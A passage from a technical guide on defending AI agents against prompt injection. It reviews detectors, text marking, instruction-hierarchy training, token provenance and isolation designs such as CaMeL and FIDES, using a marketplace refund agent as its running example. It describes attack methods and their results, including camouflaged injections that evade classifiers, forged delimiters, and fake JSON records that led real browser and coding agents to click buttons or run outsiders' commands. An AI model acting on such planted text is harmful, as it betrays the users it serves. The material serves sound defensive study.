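If a member of staff spent two minutes on each alarm, they would need about 167 hours to find nine attacks. Other rates give quite different results, again for 1,000,000 items:

| Hostile items | Share caught | False-alarm rate | Hostile items caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 0.5% | 9 | 5,000 | 0.18% |
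| 10 | 98% | 1.35% | about 10 | 13,500 | 0.07% |
| 10,000 | 90% | 0.5% | 9,000 | 4,950 | 65% |

The second row uses the rates of Chen and colleagues' detector on HTML. The last row uses roughly the share of doctored résumés that Zhang and colleagues found, and the same kind of detector is quite useful at that share. A detector's usefulness therefore depends as much on the source as on the detector itself.

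For half the alarms in the first example to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 1 in 111,000. Ordinary tests are far too small to establish a rate that low. The larger version of Prompt Guard 2 raised no false alarms on τ-bench's 1,533 harmless results, but a sample of that size can't rule out a rate of 0.2%, or 2,000 false alarms per million items. The example's rate of 0.5% is also optimistic. Munirathinam (2026), in *Beyond Pattern Matching*, cites that rate for one recent classifier, but the test set closely matched the classifier's training data.

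Chen and colleagues collected pages that a deployed browser agent had read, including about 603,000 that its classifier had flagged. They added other pages containing suspicious patterns and removed duplicates, leaving about 1.09 million. Three language models then classified 58,036 of these (5.3%) as containing real injections. Even if the classifier had flagged all 58,036, only about one in ten of its flags would have been correct.

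The simplest way to reduce false alarms is to scan fewer items. Microsoft suggests considering an exemption for trusted sources, and the refund agent doesn't need a classifier for prices or tracking codes. A second detector can also help. If it had the same rates as the first and made independent errors, requiring both to flag an item would cut the 5,000 false alarms to 25 and still catch about 8 of the 10 attacks. Real detectors often learn from similar examples, so the improvement would probably be smaller.

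### Text that fits its surroundings

Classifiers mostly recognise text that looks like an attack. In *Blind Spots in the Guard*, Pai (2026) studied domain-camouflaged injection, in which planted text imitates the vocabulary and tone of the surrounding document. The study used 45 tasks, split equally between financial, legal and general documents, and in each one the attacker wanted a particular wrong answer. Pai compared standard injections, which openly give the model orders, with camouflaged ones that another model had written to suit the document.

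The detector was a general language model that had seen five labelled examples, none of them camouflaged. Pai later added three camouflaged examples.

| Model used as the detector | Standard injections caught | Camouflaged injections caught | Camouflaged, with added examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 93.8% | 9.7% | 19.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 100% | 55.6% | 90.4% |

Both models are well behind the best available, and the improvement on Gemini suggests that a stronger model can learn to spot many of these attacks. Nearly all the misses were made with high confidence, so sending only the uncertain cases to a person would have caught few of them. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) found the same pattern in three open detectors, which missed 1% to 97% of attacks, depending on the type, and were highly confident even when wrong.

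An attack that evades a detector can still fail. With no defence, camouflaged text succeeded more often than standard injections against Gemini (66% compared with 55%) but less often against Llama (12% compared with 19%).

Pai also reported that Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, caught none of the camouflaged text. This evidence is weaker than it seems because Pai had to use stand-ins for the original camouflaged texts, and because Llama Guard 3 looks for harmful content such as violence and so caught only 11% of even the standard injections.

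Camouflaged text is hard to detect because the same words could be legitimate. A sentence recommending that investors sell a share might be the analyst's honest view or an attacker's addition, and a classifier that is given only the text can't distinguish the two. Consistent with this, automatic removal in Zhang and colleagues' tests worked much better against commands than against false statements about the case.

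Another approach is to paraphrase every document before the agent reads it, in the hope of removing any planted instruction. In *Evaluating Prompting-Based Defenses Against Domain-Camouflaged Injection Attacks* (Pai, 2026), paraphrasing cut the success rate of camouflaged attacks by 55% to 84% on invented documents. But in *PARSE* (Pai, 2026), which used 122 extracts from real company filings, regulations, research abstracts and similar texts, paraphrasing barely changed the attack success rate (24.6% with it, 25.4% without) and lowered utility from 91.8% to 82.8%. One paraphrase of a company filing dropped every figure in the original sentence.

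PARSE, the system Pai proposes instead, is more selective. If a document seems to contain instructions, PARSE scores each sentence, rewrites the suspicious ones and checks that the rewrite keeps the facts. Other documents get ordinary paraphrasing. With PARSE, the attack success rate fell to 15.6% and utility was 86.9%. The result is promising, but it is no longer statistically significant after correction for the number of defences tested, and nobody else appears to have replicated it. PARSE is also designed to preserve anything it classes as a fact, which could include a false refund amount that a buyer has planted.

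### What to do with a flagged item

The application can respond to an alarm in several ways, each with its own cost.

| Response | When it works well | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Block the item | The agent can finish without it | Honest users lose service when the alarm is false |
| Strip the suspicious part | That part is separate from what the agent needs | Useful facts can disappear, and false ones can remain |
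| Quarantine it for staff | Alarms are rare and the task can wait | Delay and labour |
| Ask the user | The user can judge the text and see who wrote it | People who see many false alarms start approving everything |

Attackers can also exploit blocking. If any flagged item stopped a refund case, a seller could block refunds by putting an obvious injection in their own listing. The agent should be able to continue without the listing or pass the case to a person, and the flag shouldn't count against the buyer.

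When false positives are a problem, Microsoft suggests switching Prompt Shields from blocking to annotating. Annotating keeps a record for later investigation, but the text still reaches the agent, so annotating alone offers no protection.

The marketplace could choose how to handle flagged text in each field. It can drop a flagged delivery note, because the agent doesn't need it. But a case can't proceed without the buyer's message, so if that is flagged, a support worker should read the original and settle the dispute. If each case includes five items of free text and the detector wrongly flags 0.5% of them, staff would have to handle about one harmless case in 40, which a refund team could probably manage.

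### When an imperfect filter is worth having

Filters miss attacks, and Microsoft advises designers to expect some to succeed. It argues that an imperfect classifier such as Prompt Shields still makes attacks harder to carry out. Alerts from Prompt Shields also go to Microsoft's security software, where staff can connect them with other signs of an attack.

Chen and colleagues' results support a separate check. They asked 15 models to classify pages and, in a separate test, to carry out tasks on the same pages. In 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection, that model had recognised the page as an attack when asked to classify it. So a filter can stop injections that the agent would otherwise follow, even if both use the same model.

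How much a filter hinders an attacker depends on what the attacker loses when an attempt fails. Suppose a marketplace's filter catches 90% of hostile messages from buyers, and the marketplace suspends an account after three flagged messages. If each attempt is independent, an attacker who keeps trying has a 27% chance of getting at least one message through before the account is suspended. Suspension is a real obstacle if opening a new account requires a verified payment card, but a minor one if new accounts are free. An attacker who can download the same filter can also test messages privately and send only one that passes, so the marketplace never sees the failures.

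Alerts are most useful when staff look for patterns in them. One flagged message is very weak evidence of an attack, given the base rate, but 40 from the same seller in an hour would be worth investigating. The marketplace should still be careful about suspending accounts automatically, because an honest buyer whose writing style triggers one false alarm may well trigger others.

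## Marking where text came from, and how those marks can be forged

A message that gets past the filter ends up in the agent's context, next to the marketplace's instructions and the support worker's request. The application assembled that context, so it has a record of where each part came from and can pass this record to the model. It might insert marks in the outside text, send that text under a separate label or, with changes to the model, attach an origin to every token. All of these make planted commands less likely to work, but they help much less when the model mistakes planted text for a trusted fact, such as the name of an email's sender.

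### Marks in the text

Spotlighting is a family of techniques from Microsoft that make outside text look different from everything else in the context. Hines, Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*, describe three variants, shown here on a harmless phrase:

| Variant | What the model receives |
|---|---|
| No mark | `In this manner Cosette` |
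| Delimiting | `<<In this manner Cosette>>` |
| Datamarking | `In^this^manner^Cosette` |
| Encoding | `SW4gdGhpcyBtYW5uZXIgQ29zZXR0ZQ==` |

Delimiting marks only the start and end of the text. Datamarking replaces every space with a symbol, and encoding converts the whole text into base64, a standard way of writing data as letters and digits. In each case, the operator explains the mark to the model and tells it not to follow any instructions in the marked text.

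The team tested this on 1,000 invented documents, each with a planted command to reply with a single keyword. When GPT-3.5 Turbo summarised them without a defence, the attack worked more than half the time. Telling the model to ignore instructions in the document made almost no difference. Adding delimiters cut the attack's success rate by about half, datamarking cut it to 3.1%, and encoding cut it to zero. Datamarking did no measurable harm on four standard language benchmarks. Encoding made GPT-3.5 Turbo much worse at its tasks, though GPT-4 still performed well with encoded text.

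These models are very old now, and the attack was crude. Spotlighting barely helped in the tests of task tampering described earlier.

Delimiters are easy to forge. An attacker who learns which symbols the application uses can put them in a document to make the marked text seem to end early. Hines and colleagues therefore advise against delimiting, and suggest choosing a new random marker for each request. If the marker has *k* characters from a set of *N*, the chance of guessing it is 1 in *N*ᵏ. For five characters from a set of 32, that is about 1 in 34 million. A random marker only stops the attacker from copying the mark, though, and the model can still follow a command that is correctly marked throughout.

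It is also unclear how much of Spotlighting's benefit comes from showing the model where text came from. Hines and colleagues say they do not clearly understand why it helps. Google's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that it works mainly by breaking up the tokens of phrases that trigger an injection. If so, a false statement with no trigger phrase would lose little of its effect. That would fit the poor result on task tampering.

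Microsoft has since released Spotlighting as a preview feature of Prompt Shields. The announcement describes the feature as transforming untrusted text before the model reads it, but the sample output is a list of suspicious passages with risk levels, which is what a classifier produces. Customers should check whether the feature transforms text, classifies it, or both.

Hines and colleagues compare the problem to early telephone networks, which sent control tones down the same line as the caller's voice. Giving the tones their own frequencies kept voices from triggering them by accident, but people who could imitate the tones made free calls. Phone companies fixed this by moving the control signals to a separate network. Current language models have no second channel, and the paper compares Spotlighting to the separate frequencies.

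### Training a model to rank its instructions

Marks work better if the model has learned what they mean. In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to put the operator's instructions above the user's, and the user's above anything in a tool result. For indirect injection, they used a second model to plant instructions in search results, then trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to answer as if the planted instructions weren't there. They treated every instruction in a tool result as one to ignore.

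OpenAI has since added a level for developers, between the system message and the user. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, state the current rule formally. Let *B*₀ be the set of all possible responses and *C*ᵢ the set that satisfies the instructions of role *i*, going from the highest role to the lowest. Then

*B*ᵢ = *B*ᵢ₋₁ ∩ *C*ᵢ if any response is in both sets, and *B*ᵢ = *B*ᵢ₋₁ otherwise.

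In other words, the model follows a lower role's instructions only if it can do so without breaking a higher role's.

Suppose the marketplace's instructions forbid refunds above the price paid, and a buyer who paid $40 demands $500. No response satisfies both, so the rule discards the buyer's demand. But if the buyer claims that the lamp cost $500, the hierarchy provides no way to judge whether that's true, because the claim isn't an instruction and doesn't exclude any response. Taken literally, the formula also lets through a planted instruction that doesn't conflict with any other, such as a request to copy the reply to another address, unless the operator has explicitly forbidden it.

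Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini on simple tasks with conflicting instructions, while an attacker model kept searching for wording that would break the current version. Robustness rose from 84.1% to 94.1% on average across 16 benchmarks, and from 63.8% to 88.2% against people who adapted their attacks. In ordinary chat, the trained model's win rate against an older OpenAI model fell from 71% to 66%.

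This training makes it more important for the application to assign roles correctly. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) points out that a model trained this way gives more influence to anything under a privileged label, so an application that mistakenly puts outside text there makes the attack stronger.

### Structured queries

A trained model can still fall for an imitation of its labels. Chen, Piet and colleagues (2024), in *StruQ*, tried to prevent this with what they call structured queries, in which the application supplies the instruction and the data separately. StruQ has two parts:

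1. Ordinary software joins the instruction and the data using reserved tokens as separators. It deletes any copy of these separators from the data, and repeats the deletion until none are left, in case removing one creates another.
2. The developer trains the model on a mixture of clean examples and examples with an extra instruction in the data. The correct answer always ignores the extra instruction.

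Reserving tokens for the separators guarantees that an attacker can't reproduce them exactly. This isn't enough by itself, because an attacker can use similar text instead. Against undefended models, imitation separators with small errors worked as well as exact copies, succeeding up to 96% of the time. After StruQ's training, the imitations succeeded at most 1% of the time.

StruQ also stopped nearly all the other handwritten attacks. Attacks that a program had optimised against the model succeeded much more often. The strongest still succeeded 58% of the time on Llama, compared with 97% without StruQ.

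In *SecAlign*, Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024) argue that StruQ's training only shows the model what a good answer looks like. SecAlign gives the model pairs of answers to the same injected input, one to the real instruction and one to the planted instruction, and trains it to prefer the first. This cut the success rate of optimised attacks to below 10% in most tests. *Meta-SecAlign* (2025) improved the method by varying where the planted instruction appears and using the model's own answers as examples.

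Those figures didn't hold up against stronger attacks. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *SecPO*, report that recent adaptive attacks beat Meta-SecAlign more than 95% of the time. They attribute this to its training, which used only weak attacks and penalised the model for drifting from its original version. The penalty is meant to preserve usefulness, but on injected inputs the developer wants the model to behave differently from the original.

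SecPO changes what the model has to stay close to. An ideal model would respond to an injected input as the original model responds to the same input without the injection:

*P*(ideal model's answer | injected input) = *P*(original model's answer | clean input).

Nobody has the ideal model, but the right-hand side is available during training because the developer made each injected input from a clean one. SecPO uses that right-hand side as the reference, and also trains on stronger attacks, each the best of 240 attempts by another model.

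On 80 AgentDojo cases, with up to 800 attempts at each, attackers succeeded in 81.3% of cases against an undefended Qwen model, 78.8% against Meta-SecAlign and 8.8% against SecPO. SecPO's utility on ordinary AgentDojo tasks was 90.7%, slightly above the undefended model's 89.7%. SecPO's large reduction in successful attacks weakens the argument that training can't do much, but persistent attackers still succeeded in 7 of the 80 cases.

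Many of the attacks that still succeed present an unauthorised action as a necessary step in the user's task. In over half of the successful attacks on another benchmark, the agent also completed the user's request, so the user might not notice anything wrong. SecPO also relies on the application to label trusted and untrusted text correctly, and its developers say that misleading information that contains no instruction remains an open problem.

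### An origin for every token

In all these methods, the model reads the label as part of its input and has to learn to follow it. An alternative is to build the text's origin into the model's calculations. *Seeing Through Conflicts* (2026) credits an early version to Wu and colleagues in 2024, who gave each level of the instruction hierarchy its own embedding. An embedding is the list of numbers that represents a token inside the model.

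Zhang, Huang and Gu (2026), in *Origin Is All You Need*, go further with what they call provenance-aware transformers. The application assigns every token to one of four "rings":

| Ring | Source |
|---|---|
| 0 | Operator's instructions |
| 1 | The model's own earlier output |
| 2 | The user, and other content the application permits |
| 3 | Untrusted outside content |

The model adds an embedding for the ring to each token's usual embedding. It also changes attention, the step that determines how much each token draws on earlier ones. Normally, the attention score between tokens *i* and *j* depends only on their representations. Here it is

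*a*ᵢⱼ = (*q*ᵢ · *k*ⱼ) / √*d* + *B*(*r*ᵢ, *r*ⱼ),

where the first term is the usual score and *B* depends only on the two tokens' rings. *B* starts out strongly negative where the model's own output, or the user's text, would draw on ring 3, and zero everywhere else. Attention weights are proportional to the exponential of the score, so a value of −5, for example, would cut an untrusted token's weight to about 1/148 of what it would otherwise be, before the weights are rescaled to add up to one.

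An attacker can't change a token's ring by rewording the text. On Llama 3 8B, the attack success rate fell from 17–24% to almost zero on three sets of attacks unlike those in training. An attack optimised with full access to the model's weights succeeded 1.4% of the time, compared with 51% without the defence. Switching off the attention term in the trained model raised the success rate on the main test to 72%, so most of the protection comes from this term.

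The results are less useful than they look for an agent that has to read outside text. In the training examples, and in the held-out test built the same way, the planted words are in ring 3 and the rest of the document is in ring 2, so the labels mark exactly which words are the attack. A real application can record that an email came from outside, but not which sentence in it is hostile, so it would have to put the whole email in ring 3. Zhang, Huang and Gu acknowledge that the model then suppresses legitimate content as strongly as the attack.

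Neither ring is right for a buyer's message in the marketplace, just as neither "trusted" nor "untrusted" was. The researchers suggest adding more rings, which might help, but they didn't test this.

### Trusted and untrusted fields in the same record

Even a perfect separation of instructions from data would not separate trusted data from untrusted data. Agent data injection exploits this weakness. Choi, Kim and colleagues named and tested the attack in July 2026 in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*.

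One scheme divides an agent's data into trusted data, which the tool or the agent generates, and untrusted data, which an outsider can influence. In an email record, the field names, message ID and sender are trusted because the email service supplies them. The subject and body are untrusted. Trusted data also includes the record of which tools the agent has called and what they returned.

Write *I* for the instructions, *T* for the trusted data, *U* for the untrusted data and *A* for the attacker's addition, which always arrives inside *U*. The symbol ‖ means "with this text added". In instruction injection, the model behaves as if the addition were part of the instructions:

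*M*(*I*, *T*, *U* ‖ *A*) ≈ *M*(*I* ‖ *A*, *T*, *U*).

In agent data injection, it behaves as if the addition were part of the trusted data:

*M*(*I*, *T*, *U* ‖ *A*) ≈ *M*(*I*, *T* ‖ *A*, *U*).

The agent still carries out the user's task, but with a false record of the facts. Training a model to ignore commands in data doesn't address this, because the data may not contain any commands.

Tools often return records in JSON, a text format that uses punctuation to mark where each field begins and ends. Suppose a buyer sends the marketplace an email and formats part of the body to look like a second email, from the head of refunds. When the email software writes the record, it adds a character before any punctuation in the body that could be mistaken for structure. A parser, the program that reads such records, follows exact rules, so it treats the fake email as part of the body of the buyer's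 email.

A language model has learned from examples what the start of a new record usually looks like, and it has no parser to check, so text that looks close enough can pass for one. The model may therefore read one email as two, the second with a genuine-looking sender. The imitation doesn't need the right punctuation. On GPT-5.2, characters that no JSON parser would accept as structure worked about as often as the closest imitations.

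Choi and colleagues showed that this works on real products:

- **Web agents.** A planted product review got Claude in Chrome, Google's Antigravity and Nanobrowser to press a button of the attacker's choice, such as "Buy Now", while summarising reviews. The review imitated the label that the agent uses to identify a button.
- **Coding agents.** Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI ran an outsider's command because a comment appeared to come from one of the project's maintainers. All three also merged hostile code after a planted description made it seem that they had already reviewed it.

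ChatGPT Atlas resisted the button attack because it labels page elements with random codes instead of consecutive numbers. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have acknowledged the reports.

### How often it works

Choi and colleagues first gave six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google a single record and a simple question, such as who wrote the first comment. The models returned the attacker's data in 31.3% to 43.3% of attack cases with JSON records, and in 33.3% to 100% with web pages.

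They then tested a complete GPT-5.2 agent on the AgentDojo benchmark. Without added defences, instruction injection succeeded in 0.2% of 935 attempts, and data injection in 49.1% of 108.

The gap partly reflects how familiar the attacks were. The instruction attacks came with a well-known benchmark, and developers have spent years training models against similar ones, whereas the data attacks were new. So the 0.2% doesn't mean that GPT-5.2 would resist an attacker who adapts, and newer models may do better on data injection once developers train against it. To inject data, an attacker also has to learn the format of the tool's records, which is often easy because many tools are open source.

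### Which defences help

Four versions of the agent show the trade-off between security and utility:

| Defence | Data injection succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 49.1% | 86.5% |
| Unpredictable field names | 28.7% | 83.3% |
| Progent's tool policy | 22.2% | 81.4% |
| CaMeL, strict mode | 0% | 36.5% |

CaMeL keeps the model that reads untrusted text away from the tools, while ordinary software tracks where each value came from and labels how far to trust it. In strict mode it stopped every attack, but the agent completed less than half as many tasks as before. In normal mode, 23.1% of the attacks succeeded, which the researchers traced to a bug that dropped the trust label when a model extracted a value from a tool's reply. Even a sound design therefore depends on the software keeping the label at every step.

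Using unpredictable field names takes far fewer resources. The application adds a random code to each name, so that "sender" might become "sender_f7x9k2", and tells the model to trust only fields with the right code. An attacker who wrote an email before the code was generated can't have included it. Most of the attacks that still worked added a fake item to a list that the agent had to process as a whole, such as an extra transaction in a list it had to total. The agent counted the item even though its field names had the wrong code. The method also works only on data with named fields, so it can't protect ordinary prose.

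Choi and colleagues also tested a defence that strips the untrusted fields of punctuation that could be mistaken for structure, but they tested it only on single models. The ranges below cover the six models on JSON records.

| Defence | Data injection succeeded | Ordinary questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.3% to 43.3% | 81.2% to 84.8% |
| Unpredictable field names | 0% to 3.0% | 74.1% to 83.9% |
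| Stripping punctuation | 0% to 3.0% | 67.9% to 72.3% |

Stripping has to remove a lot of text because so many characters can be mistaken for structure, and it damages web addresses and file paths that the agent needs. Unpredictable names are the better choice here. They also did far better in this test than in the agent test, probably because most questions in this test asked for one particular field.

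Detectors did little to stop the data attacks. Prompt Guard 2 flagged 326 of the 935 instruction attacks but none of the 108 data attacks, which succeeded 50.0% of the time with it in place. A second tool, AlignmentCheck, uses a model to judge whether the agent's actions fit the user's request. It allowed 94 of the 108 attacks and referred the other 14 to a person, but gave the planted data as the reason for only one of those referrals. This is expected because the agent's actions do fit the request.

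### Checking the original record

A rule such as "trust only maintainers" is sensible, but it gives little protection if the model applies it by reading names. Ordinary software should apply it to the original record, before the text reaches the model. For a coding agent, the software would:

1. fetch the comments as structured data and read them with a parser
2. look up each author's account number, not the display name, in the project's current list of maintainers
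3. discard every comment by anyone else
4. pass what is left to the model.

The parser treats a forged maintainer's comment as part of the outsider's longer comment, so the third step removes all of it. Stolen accounts and pasted-in text can still get past this check.

The refund agent can't discard buyers' messages, but software can check facts that don't depend on them, such as whether a manager has approved a large refund. If the agent needs the total of a buyer's past refunds, the software should calculate it from the parsed records. That would keep out fake items like the one that got past unpredictable field names.

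The same applies when the agent asks a person for permission. Claude in Chrome asked users to confirm a click without showing which button it would press. A useful confirmation screen would name the button, or the author of a comment, and take that information from the original record rather than from the model's explanation.

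## Isolating the part of the agent that reads untrusted text

Filters, marks and training make a model less likely to follow hostile text. Isolation limits what can happen when a model follows it anyway. With isolation, the marketplace doesn't need to identify hostile messages from buyers, because no buyer's message can add a step to the agent's task. A message can still change the facts the agent works with, which causes most of the difficulty with isolation.

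### Two models with different jobs

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed splitting the agent between two models. A planning model receives the user's request and can call tools, but never receives untrusted text. A reading model processes the untrusted text but has no tools. Ordinary software, which Willison calls the controller, carries values between them. If a support worker asks for a summary of a buyer's latest message, the steps are:

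1. The planning model requests the message. The controller fetches it, stores it as `$VAR1` and gives the planning model only that name.
2. The planning model requests a summary of `$VAR1`. The controller puts the real text into the reading model's prompt.
3. The controller stores the summary as `$VAR2`, and again passes on only the name.
4. The planning model asks the controller to display `$VAR2`, and the support worker reads the summary.

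A planted command can take over the reading model and spoil the summary, but it can't issue a refund. Willison allows one exception to the rule about names. The planning model may receive the reading model's answer if that answer has to come from a fixed set of categories and software confirms that it does.

Willison called this solution "pretty bad". It makes an assistant harder to build and less pleasant to use, and the protection fails if a single mistake lets untrusted text reach the planning model. The summary can also mislead the person who reads it. For example, a buyer's message could cause the reading model to report that a manager has already approved the refund.

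Two years later, *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, a paper from Google DeepMind, described a further flaw. Willison (2025) goes through the paper's main example in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. A user asks an assistant to send Bob a document, and both Bob's address and the document's name are in meeting notes. The planning model has the reading model extract the address. If an attacker has tampered with the notes, the reading model may return the attacker's address. The assistant then follows the steps the user wanted but sends the document to the attacker.

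### CaMeL on the refund agent

The DeepMind paper's system, CaMeL, keeps the two models and adds a custom interpreter, which is ordinary software. The planning model writes the whole task as a program in a restricted form of Python. The interpreter runs the program, tracks where each value came from and which other values it was derived from, and checks tool calls against a policy.

Suppose the support worker asks the agent to settle the complaint about the lamp, order 1182. The planning model's instructions include the marketplace's policy on damaged goods. It might write something like this:

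```
order    = get_order("1182")
messages = get_messages("1182")
problem  = ask_reading_model("What does the buyer report?", messages,
                             choices=["damaged", "missing", "other"])
if problem == "damaged":
    refund(order="1182", amount=order.price_paid)
else:
    send_to_staff("1182")
```

The planning model finishes this program before anything fetches the buyer's messages, so the messages can't change it. As the program runs, the interpreter gives each value a label:

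| Value | Where it came from | Label |
|---|---|---|
| `"1182"` | Support worker's request | Trusted |
| `order.price_paid` | Payment software | Trusted |
| `messages` | Buyer | Untrusted |
| `problem` | Reading model's answer about `messages` | Untrusted |

Before the refund call, the interpreter applies the marketplace's policy, which might require the order number to come from the support worker and the amount from the price field. Both do, so the $40 refund goes through.

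If the planning model had mistakenly written a program that took the refund amount from the reading model, a buyer could plant a figure of $500. But the refund would have a protection that Bob's document lacked. The amount would carry the label of the messages it came from, and the interpreter would block the call or hold it for the support worker's approval.

The example works only if the labels apply to fields, as in the inventory, because the order record also contains the buyer's delivery note.

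The policy also lets the buyer's message decide whether a refund happens at all, through the line beginning with `if`.

### Labels that combine

Information-flow control is a much older technique for tracking data through software. Each piece of data carries labels, and the software uses them to label anything made from that data. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) applies the technique to agents in a system called FIDES, developed at Microsoft.

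FIDES uses two labels. The integrity label is either trusted (T) or untrusted (U). The confidentiality label lists the people who may read the data. If *z* comes from *x* and *y*, its label is

ℓ(*z*) = ℓ(*x*) ⊔ ℓ(*y*),

where ⊔ means the least restrictive label that is at least as restrictive as both. For integrity, one untrusted input makes the result untrusted. For confidentiality, only people who may read every input may read the result. If A, B and C may read one document and B, C and D may read another, only B and C may read a summary of both.

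As a precaution, this rule treats a model as having used all of its input, because software can't easily determine which parts the model used.

A policy then sets conditions on each tool call. For the refund agent's email tool, the marketplace might require a trusted decision to send and a trusted recipient's address. It might let the body contain untrusted text, as long as every recipient may read it. Here is how the policy would treat two emails to the buyer:

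| | Email with the outcome | Email that also quotes an internal note |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer's message | U; buyer, seller, staff | U; buyer, seller, staff |
| Price paid | T; buyer, seller, staff | T; buyer, seller, staff |
| Fraud team's note | Not used | T; staff |
| Label of the body | U; buyer, seller, staff | U; staff |
| Buyer's address, from the account record | T | T |
| Result | Allowed | Refused, because the buyer may not read the body |

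The software refuses the second email whether the note got in through planted text or through an honest mistake by the model.

Unlike in CaMeL, the planning model in FIDES chooses one step at a time and receives trusted results directly. Software replaces a result with a variable name only if the result would make the model's context less trusted. The model can read the hidden result if it needs to, but its context then counts as untrusted, and the policy may block later actions such as refunds.

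A safer option is to limit the reading model's answer to a strict format, as described earlier. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit of information, so a policy might reasonably let it influence an action. A choice among the three options in the refund program carries at most about 1.6 bits.

FIDES tracks data that the agent copies, but not what an outsider could infer from the agent's behaviour. If the agent emailed sellers only when the fraud team had left a note, a seller who received an email could learn that the note existed, even if the email contained none of its text.

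### Results on AgentDojo

The DeepMind paper reported in 2025 that CaMeL "effectively solves" the AgentDojo benchmark. Costa and colleagues got a similar result with FIDES on GPT-4o. FIDES and its policies reduced the number of successful attacks from 152, against an ordinary agent without checks, to zero. The researchers excluded three cases from the FIDES count because the benchmark had scored them incorrectly.

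The cost was in ordinary tasks. The table gives the percentage completed when there was no attack, in four simulated settings:

| Agent | Office work | Travel | Banking | Workplace chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Ordinary agent with labels and policies | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES with the same policies | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

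Hiding untrusted text in variables clearly helps in three of the four settings. Travel is the exception, because its policies let many tools run in an untrusted context anyway, and GPT-4o often mishandled the variables. With o1, a stronger model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks.

The security result, a score of zero, is less impressive than it looks because Costa and colleagues labelled a field untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it. That is a sensible way to test the mechanism, but the marketplace can't label its fields this way because it has no list of future attacks. It has to rely on its own inventory of who can write to each field.

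Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, many of whom also worked on FIDES, argue that such comparisons are unfair to isolation. Systems like FIDES and CaMeL can reduce task completion on AgentDojo by up to 30%, but the undefended agent in the comparison acts without supervision, which real products often don't allow. GitHub Copilot Chat in the Visual Studio Code editor, for example, runs read-only tools by itself but asks the user to approve others. So the team counted how often a person would have to step in. These are the results with OpenAI's o3-mini:

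| Agent | Approvals needed across completed tasks | Tasks completed with no approvals |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, with approval for every consequential action | 48.2 | 24.3% |
| Ordinary agent with labels | 32.4 | 35.5% |
| FIDES | 18.8 | 50.1% |
| Prudentia | about 17 | 59.1% |

Prudentia, the team's improved version of FIDES, gives the planning model the labels and policies so that the model can plan around them. It can also ask a person to endorse a whole document instead of approving each action, so an email listing ten jobs needs one endorsement rather than ten approvals.

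Endorsing a document is riskier than it looks because the planning model then treats everything in it as trusted. The person endorsing it has to notice any hostile text, including text that may be invisible on the screen. The researchers assumed that people would always stop harmful actions. With the refund agent, it would be a mistake for the worker to endorse a buyer's message, because the buyer has an interest in the outcome and the worker would be vouching for every claim in the message.

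### Simpler designs

Many applications don't need CaMeL or FIDES. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six designs that each give up some flexibility. The guiding principle is that once an agent has taken in untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any action with harmful side effects.

| Design | How it works | A task it suits | What hostile text can still do |
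|---|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never receives the results | A chatbot that links customers to their last order or the password page | Almost nothing, if it is only in the results |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before reading any data | Emailing today's calendar to the user's boss | Change what the email says |
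| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns, say, yes or no, and the agent combines the answers | Finding this month's invoices in a folder | Get its own document wrongly included |
| Dual model | The planning model handles untrusted values only by name | An email or booking assistant | Change the values that the reading model extracts |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program, as in CaMeL | The same, when the task needs conditions or loops | Change values, unless a policy checks them |
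| Context minimisation | Software removes the user's request before the model writes its reply | A chatbot that quotes car prices to customers who want a discount | Affect which search the chatbot runs |

A fixed plan protects very little if the tools in it are too general. In one of the paper's case studies, an assistant that organises a user's files commits in advance to using only two commands, one to find files and one to move them. Planted text could still get it to find sensitive files and move them to a public drive. It is safer to have a separate model read each file and return a category from a list, because a hostile file can then affect only how the assistant treats that file.

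Fixing an agent's plan in advance can also remove the feature that made the agent useful. Another case study covers an agent that answers questions by querying a database. If no model may read the results, text planted in the database can't influence a model, but the agent also can't tell when the results fail to answer the question, so it can't respond by trying another query.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think an email assistant's sequence of actions should very rarely depend on what an outsider wrote, so the assistant can plan its actions before reading untrusted text and lose little usefulness. But an attacker could still use an email to affect the text of a reply, for instance by getting the assistant to encode confidential information in invisible characters.

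Two research systems, IsolateGPT and ACE, separate the apps connected to an assistant. IsolateGPT gives each app its own model and memory, and a central hub passes requests between apps with the user's permission. This suits an assistant with many apps from different developers, if most requests need only one of them. ACE first writes an abstract plan from trusted information, then matches its steps to the installed apps and checks the resulting plan before running it, so it better suits tasks that combine several apps. Neither would help the marketplace much, because its hostile text arrives through apps that the refund agent is supposed to use.

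The marketplace could reasonably combine several designs. An action selector can answer a buyer who only wants to know when a refund will arrive. Map-reduce suits notes on past cases, where each note produces an outcome and a reason code. Disputes need a program with conditions, so they need something like CaMeL.

### False values in an unchanged plan

Isolation controls which actions an agent can take more reliably than it controls the facts the agent bases them on. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) studied this in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, using agents that operate a computer through screenshots and mouse clicks. The planning model never receives the screenshots, so it has to write a plan in advance with a branch for each thing that might appear, commonly including one to close cookie banners.

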